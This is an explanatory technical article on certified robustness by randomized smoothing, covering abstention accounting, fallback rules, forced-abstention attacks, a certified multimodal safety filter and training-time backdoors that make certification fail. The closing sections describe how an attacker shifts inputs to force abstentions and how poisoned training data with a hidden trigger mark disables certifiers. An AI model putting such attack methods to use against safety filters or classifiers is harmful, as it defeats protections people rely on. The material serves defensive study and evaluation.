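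These results describe two different systems. The 4% applies to a model that always answers and issues no certificates, so it cannot be combined with the certified radii from the first experiment.

The insurance results also leave the denominator for accuracy unstated, but a reader can work it out. At σ = 1, going from 1,000 to 5,000 votes cut the abstained share from 8.1% to 3.6% and raised accuracy from 82.0% to 84.2%. If accuracy covered only answered queries, the number of correct answers would have grown by 5.9% of all queries, which is more than the 4.5% that were newly answered. The accuracy figure therefore almost certainly counts abstentions as errors. In that case, about half of the newly answered queries were correct, which is no better than guessing between two classes and is expected for inputs so close to a tie.

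### How abstained pixels can raise the mIoU

On Cityscapes images at half width and height, Fischer and colleagues report an mIoU of 0.54 for the smoothed model and 0.51 for its base model. The smoothed model's higher score seems odd, since it abstains on some pixels. In the full-size results mentioned earlier, it also has a higher mIoU than the base model, but a lower accuracy.

The reported accuracy counts every pixel, so an abstention is an error, while the reported mean intersection over union (mIoU) leaves out abstention as a class. Suppose an image has 100 *person* pixels. The base model labels 80 of them correctly, misses 20 and wrongly labels 40 background pixels as *person*. Its intersection over union for *person* is 80/140 = 0.57.

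Now suppose the smoothed model gives the same labels but abstains on 10 of the 80 correct pixels, 10 of the 20 missed ones and 30 of the 40 false ones. Leaving out the abstention class could mean either of two calculations:

- If the abstained *person* pixels stay in the union, the score is 70/110 = 0.64.
- If the calculation ignores every abstained pixel, the score is 70/90 = 0.78.

Both scores are higher than the base model's, although the smoothed model labels fewer *person* pixels correctly. Fischer and colleagues note that their model's abstentions fall mostly on wrongly labelled areas or on areas the evaluation ignores, a pattern that produces this effect. Majority voting may also have corrected some labels, so the gain of 0.03 has at least two possible causes and is not evidence that smoothing improves segmentation. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping abstained pixels in the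 union and stating that they did so.

Fischer and colleagues also average the mIoU over images and classes. Many benchmarks instead add up the pixels of the whole test set before dividing. The two methods can give different scores for the same output, so their scores are not comparable.

Reports should give separate results for small classes. In the face images of Niazi and colleagues, ordinary smoothing loses the eyes, brows and lips first, and loses larger regions only at higher noise. These small features cover so few pixels that a network could lose them entirely with little effect on the overall abstention rate or accuracy.

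### The radius in pixel terms

Most readers need to see a radius of 0.17 as a change in brightness to understand it. With colour values from 0 to 1, the radii measured on Cityscapes allow the following changes, in steps out of 255.

| Radius | One colour value | Every value in a 10 × 10-pixel patch | Every value in a 100 × 100-pixel patch | Every value in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 43 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
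| 0.41 | 105 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.82 | 210 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

These certificates do not cover even a small visible sticker. A sticker that changes a 10 × 10-pixel patch by 50 steps has a norm of 3.4, four times the largest radius in the table.

The conversion depends on where the program adds the noise. Image networks usually standardise their input by subtracting the mean of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before this step, so their radii apply to the original 0-to-1 values. If a program adds the noise afterwards, a radius of 0.17 covers a change of only about 10 steps in one colour value instead of 43.

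The paper by Fischer and colleagues does not state the pixel scale or the order of these steps. The table is based on the assumption that they followed the convention of Cohen and colleagues. This assumption fits the noise levels they chose, but it needs checking in the code before anyone relies on it.

*Robust Privacy* reports a median radius of 13.1 at σ = 1 with 1,000 votes and α = 0.01, although no radius can exceed 2.6σ at those settings. The number makes sense if it is in years of age, the private attribute in that experiment. The model uses standardised ages, and a standard deviation of about 16 years would reproduce the published radii at low noise. At σ = 0.1, for example, unanimous votes would then give a radius of about 4.2 years, and the paper reports 4.15.

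### Running cost

On an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, Fischer and colleagues needed 70 to 230 seconds to certify a street scene, compared with about 0.4 seconds for one run of the base model. Each vote requires one run, so 10 votes to pick the candidates and 100 to test them take 110 × 0.4 = 44 seconds, and computing the p-values adds about 30. With 500 test votes, the total is about 234 seconds. Faster code for the p-values would save at most about 40% of the time in the first case and 13% in the second.

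A 2025 comparison by Massena and colleagues found a similar gap, with SEGCERTIFY about 600 times slower than the Lipschitz network. SEGCERTIFY also certified fewer pixels correctly at a radius of 0.1, 53% compared with 82%, but the sample was again very small, at 60 votes per pixel. With σ = 0.3 and α = 0.001, a pixel needed 58 of those votes to pass.

Computing time also limits how many inputs researchers test. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 votes, so the full validation set of 50,000 images would have taken 64 days on one GPU. They certified 500 images, which takes about 15 hours. With 500 images, a certified accuracy of 49% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between methods may be due to chance.

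False certificates add much less uncertainty. At α = 0.001, a run of 500 images should contain at most 0.5 false certificates on average. When Cohen and colleagues corrected their results for possible false certificates, the change was barely visible.

Segmentation studies often use only 100 images. These contain about 200 million pixels, but results for pixels in the same image tend to be correlated, so the standard error should be calculated from the variation between images.

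### What a report has to state

- The noise level σ, the scale of the input values, whether the noise comes before or after standardisation, and the noise level used in training.
- The threshold τ and the radius R, with an example of a change that R covers.
- The failure probability α, both sample counts (n₀ and n) and the correction for multiple tests, including any permitted errors.
- The abstained share, overall and for each class.
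- Certified accuracy over all inputs at a stated radius, and the share certified with a wrong label.
- The mIoU, how it treats abstained pixels, and whether it averages over images or adds up all pixels first.
- The number of test inputs and how the researchers chose them.
- The time per input and the hardware.

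## Running a system that abstains: fallback rules and forced abstentions

When a model abstains, the system running it needs a fallback rule. The system can refuse to answer, ask a person, use an ordinary model without a certificate, or assume the safer label. This choice also affects inputs that would normally be certified, because an attacker may be able to make the model abstain on them and so trigger the fallback.

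### What each fallback does to the guarantee

A deployed system receives images that someone may already have altered. If it certifies *road* for a pixel, the smoothed model also labels that pixel *road* in the original image, provided the change was smaller than R. This guarantee holds under any fallback rule. The rule determines how the system handles the pixels it abstains on, and an attacker can influence which pixels those are.

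If the procedure would certify the correct label on the unaltered input by only a small margin, an attacker can cause these outputs with a change smaller than R.

| When the procedure abstains, the system | Possible outputs under attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| refuses to answer | correct label or no answer | lost service |
| asks a person | correct label or the person's answer | time and staff |
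| uses an uncertified model | any label | the guarantee itself |
| assumes the safer label | correct label or the safer label | false alarms |

In a street scene, refusing means the vehicle slows down or stops, which is dangerous on a motorway. Asking a person means the driver takes over, because nobody can label thousands of blank pixels in every frame. An ordinary network could fill in the blanks and would usually be right, but an attacker could force abstentions on a pedestrian and fool that network in the same place. If the vehicle treats blank pixels in its path as obstacles, an abstention can cause needless braking but cannot make a pedestrian look like free road.

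An intrusion detector is safer if it labels abstained traffic *attack* and blocks it. An attacker then has to obtain a certified *benign* label, which is much harder than causing an abstention. But blocking also stops legitimate connections, and human review quickly becomes impractical. Even at the 8% abstention rate of the traffic-aware method described earlier, a network with a million connections a day would produce 80,000 cases. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take more than 80 analysts a full working day.

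Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe this choice as giving up either integrity (how well the system does its task under attack) or availability. If the system abstains on a share *a* of inputs, its average utility is

(1 − a) × utility of the model + a × utility of the fallback.

For example, if the model is right on 95% of the inputs it answers and the fallback on 60%, the system is right on 91.5% of inputs at *a* = 10% and on 63.5% at *a* = 90%. The average cost per input is the model's cost plus *a* times the fallback's, because the model always runs first. The utility formula can overestimate the system's performance when an attacker chooses inputs on which the fallback fails.

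### How an attacker can force an abstention

Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an attacker can make PREDICT abstain without leaving the certified radius. The attacker shifts the input until the winning label has just over half the probability and its rival just under half. The smoothed model's label stays the same, but the votes become too close to show clearly which label leads.

An input with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25 has a certified radius of 0.320. In the worst case, a change of norm 0.31 lowers p to 0.517. With 1,000 votes, α = 0.001 and a single rival label, PREDICT then abstains about 99% of the time. The abstention rate under attack could therefore be higher than the low rates Cohen and colleagues measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

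In segmentation, a much smaller change can be enough. By the worst-case formula, a change of norm *d* can lower a pixel's top-class probability to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

The standard radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(τ). If p is just above τ, the formula gives almost exactly Φ(0), or one half, at d = R. The pixel's most probable label is therefore safe throughout the radius. But the thresholded output becomes an abstention as soon as the probability falls to τ, which can happen at the distance

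d = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the standard radius is 0.17 and the distances are as follows.

| True p | Abstention possible from | Label change possible from | Lowest possible p at R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.008 | 0.177 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.042 | 0.210 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.152 | 0.320 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.243 | 0.411 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.413 | 0.582 | 0.95 |

In the first row, changing one colour value by about two brightness steps could cause an abstention. Real networks may tolerate larger changes, because the formula assumes the least favourable base model. The most damaging direction can also differ between pixels, so a single change to the image may not be the worst case for every pixel.

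This is why the theorem of Fischer and colleagues is stated more strongly than its proof supports. The linear worst-case model is a counterexample to the theorem as worded. A correct version would state that the output within R is either the same label or an abstention. The difference hardly matters if the only concern is a wrong certified label, but a system that falls back on an uncertified model when it abstains loses its guarantee.

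Forced abstentions can also weaken privacy. The protection in *Robust Privacy* depends on nearby inputs receiving the same label. If the service shows its abstentions, one of two nearby inputs may get a label and the other an abstention, so an observer can tell them apart.

### Ruling out both a wrong label and an abstention

Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying a radius within which the winning label keeps a margin over its rivals. For segmentation, the distance formula above gives the condition. No change smaller than R can cause a wrong label or an abstention if

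p ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + R/σ).

At the standard radius, R/σ equals Φ⁻¹(τ), so the right-hand side becomes Φ(2Φ⁻¹(τ)). This is 0.911 for τ = 0.75 and 0.9995 for τ = 0.95.

An operator can check the condition with two thresholds. The deployed system abstains below 0.75, while a separate certification run tests whether p exceeds 0.911. For a Cityscapes image with α = 0.001, the certification run needs at least 232 votes instead of 75. With τ = 0.95, the minimum rises from 419 votes to about 43,000, so the stronger guarantee is practical only at moderate thresholds.

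The condition applies to exact probabilities, but in the deployed system a pixel must also pass a test based on a finite number of votes on the altered image, which requires a further margin. The next table gives the p that a pixel needs on the original image to have a 99% chance of passing after the worst change of norm R, with τ = 0.75 and the Bonferroni correction for a Cityscapes image.

| Votes on the altered image | Required p on the original image |
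|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 0.911 |

With 100 votes, a pixel with p = 0.99 abstains 8% of the time on the original image and up to 88% of the time under attack. Preventing forced abstentions therefore requires far more votes than SEGCERTIFY usually takes.

The Cityscapes measurements of Anani and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how many pixels an attacker could force to abstain. At σ = 0.25, SEGCERTIFY abstained on 7% of pixels at τ = 0.75 and on 12% at τ = 0.95. The other 88% almost certainly have a p above 0.95, which meets the stronger condition for τ = 0.75. If the system draws about 2,000 votes, an attack of norm 0.17 should therefore force abstentions on few pixels beyond that 12%. On COCO-Stuff, the abstention rates are 20% and 31%. These are averages over whole images, and an attacker might concentrate on the pixels of one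 pedestrian.

### Combining a certified model with an accurate one

An uncertified fallback is attractive because ordinary networks are more accurate on unaltered inputs. ACES, the system introduced in *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022), uses such a fallback but keeps some guarantees by also certifying the decision about which model answers.

1. A selector labels many noisy copies of the input and votes on whether the smoothed model or the ordinary network should answer. It chooses the smoothed model when that model's base network gives most of its score to a few classes, as measured by entropy.
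2. If the selector clearly chooses the smoothed model and that model has a certified label, ACES returns the label. Its radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the smoothed model's.
3. If the selector clearly chooses the ordinary network, ACES returns that network's label with a radius of zero.
4. If the votes do not settle the choice, ACES returns a label without a certificate when the two models agree. Otherwise it abstains.

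The selector and the smoothed model each use half of α. Within the certified radius, an attacker cannot change the smoothed label or the exact selector's choice. A rule such as "use the ordinary network whenever CERTIFY abstains" lacks this protection. ACES can still abstain near the edge of the radius, because a vote over finitely many samples may not determine the selector's choice there.

The selection threshold θ controls how many inputs go to the smoothed model. The results below are for 500 ImageNet images at σ = 0.5.

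| θ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network only) | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 (smoothed model only) | 57.2% | 42.2% |

Setting θ = 0.1 adds 23 percentage points of accuracy and loses 14 points of certified accuracy compared with the smoothed model alone. But only about a third of the correct answers have a certificate at radius 1.0. The system should therefore pass on the radius with each label, so that a vehicle's planner, for example, does not treat an uncertified *road* label like a certified one.

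### When one error is worse than the other

Assuming the safer label amounts to using different thresholds for different labels. Suppose a vehicle converts every vote to *drivable* or *not drivable*. It treats a pixel as drivable only if the test shows that *drivable* has a probability above τ, and as an obstacle otherwise. If *not drivable* has probability q at a pedestrian's pixel, an attacker has to push it below 1 − τ to make the pixel drivable. That takes a change of norm at least

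σ(Φ⁻¹(q) + Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With σ = 0.25, τ = 0.95 and evenly split votes (q = 0.5), this distance is 0.41, the full standard radius. SEGCERTIFY would abstain on this pixel, but the fallback rule prevents any smaller change from making it drivable. Too few votes can only add false obstacles. The rule gives real road little protection from becoming an obstacle. If a piece of road has a *drivable* probability of 0.96, a change of norm 0.026 could be enough.

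*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, from May 2026, uses a far more extreme threshold in a safety filter for combinations of text and images. It certifies only that an *unsafe* flag will remain, and the flag remains as long as the probability of *unsafe* under noise exceeds τ = 0.000046. Since Φ⁻¹(τ) is about −3.91, the radius for changes to the image alone is

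σ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 3.91).

An input that is labelled *unsafe* on half its noisy copies therefore has a radius of 3.91σ, whereas a majority rule would give it zero. In the paper's main comparison, the average radius for the image alone was 3.99. The noise level appears to be σ = 1, so nearly all of that radius comes from the choice of threshold. When the attacker could also append one token (a word or part of a word) to the text, the average was 3.76.

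Under the formula, a lower threshold makes the *unsafe* flag easier to certify. An appendix claims the opposite, that the low threshold demands a classifier that is highly confident in its *unsafe* label. The appendix also calls the threshold conservative, which is true only in the sense that the rule flags more inputs, including safe ones. A harmless picture that gets one *unsafe* vote in a thousand is well above the threshold. Anyone who adopts this rule should first measure how many safe inputs it flags.

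Using this threshold in deployment also requires many noisy copies of each input. If an attack pushes the *unsafe* probability down to τ, 10,000 copies will produce no *unsafe* votes 63% of the time, while 100,000 will produce at least one 99% of the time. The paper reports about 156 seconds for 10,000 image-only runs on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, so 100,000 would take roughly 26 minutes per input.

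The low threshold makes a flag hard to remove. In the paper's test, an attack that changed both text and image within the certified limits produced an average *safe* figure of 74%, far below the 99.995% needed to remove the flag. If that figure is the average probability of *safe* under noise, as the comparison implies, the attack would have removed many of these flags under a majority rule.

### Attacks planted during training

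An attacker who can influence training may be able to cause abstentions at will. Lorenz and colleagues studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a network shows only when the input contains a particular mark. Earlier backdoors made a network return a wrong label, but theirs makes certification fail. The network still performs normally on unmarked images, so an ordinary test before deployment reveals almost nothing about the backdoor.

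Lorenz and colleagues tested two attackers, one who controls the whole training process and one who can only add a few manipulated examples to the training data. On traffic signs, adding 1% of such examples lowered the share of marked images with a certificate from 73% to 32%, while the share for unmarked images stayed at 73%. On handwritten digits, the largest drop from 1% manipulated data was about 85 percentage points. The abstract gives 95 points for this kind of attack, but that figure comes from an experiment in which the attacker controlled training.

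The experiments tested only deterministic certifiers, but Lorenz and colleagues think smoothing probably has the same weakness. Smoothing's certificates would not prevent the attack, because the mark on the digit images was a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels, a change of norm 4, which is far outside the usual radii. Noise at σ = 0.25 would not hide the patch either. Lorenz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which manipulated training data reduced the radii that smoothing could certify for a chosen class.

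Existing defences did not solve the problem. Removing the least active parts of a digit network raised the certified share of marked images from 16% to 38%, compared with 91% for unmarked ones. Two detection methods missed the backdoor because they look for one that favours a particular label, and this one does not.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. Their example is an app store that scans new software for malware and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. If an attacker hides the mark in a widely used software library, reviewers suddenly receive a large number of harmless apps, and important updates have to wait. A test with ordinary data would have suggested that a small team was enough.

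Operators can rehearse this situation by running the system with every output set to abstain. They can also track the share of abstentions from each input source, since a sudden rise may be the first sign of an attack. With adaptive sampling, the maximum number of votes per input also stops an attacker from using up computing time with inputs whose votes are nearly tied.
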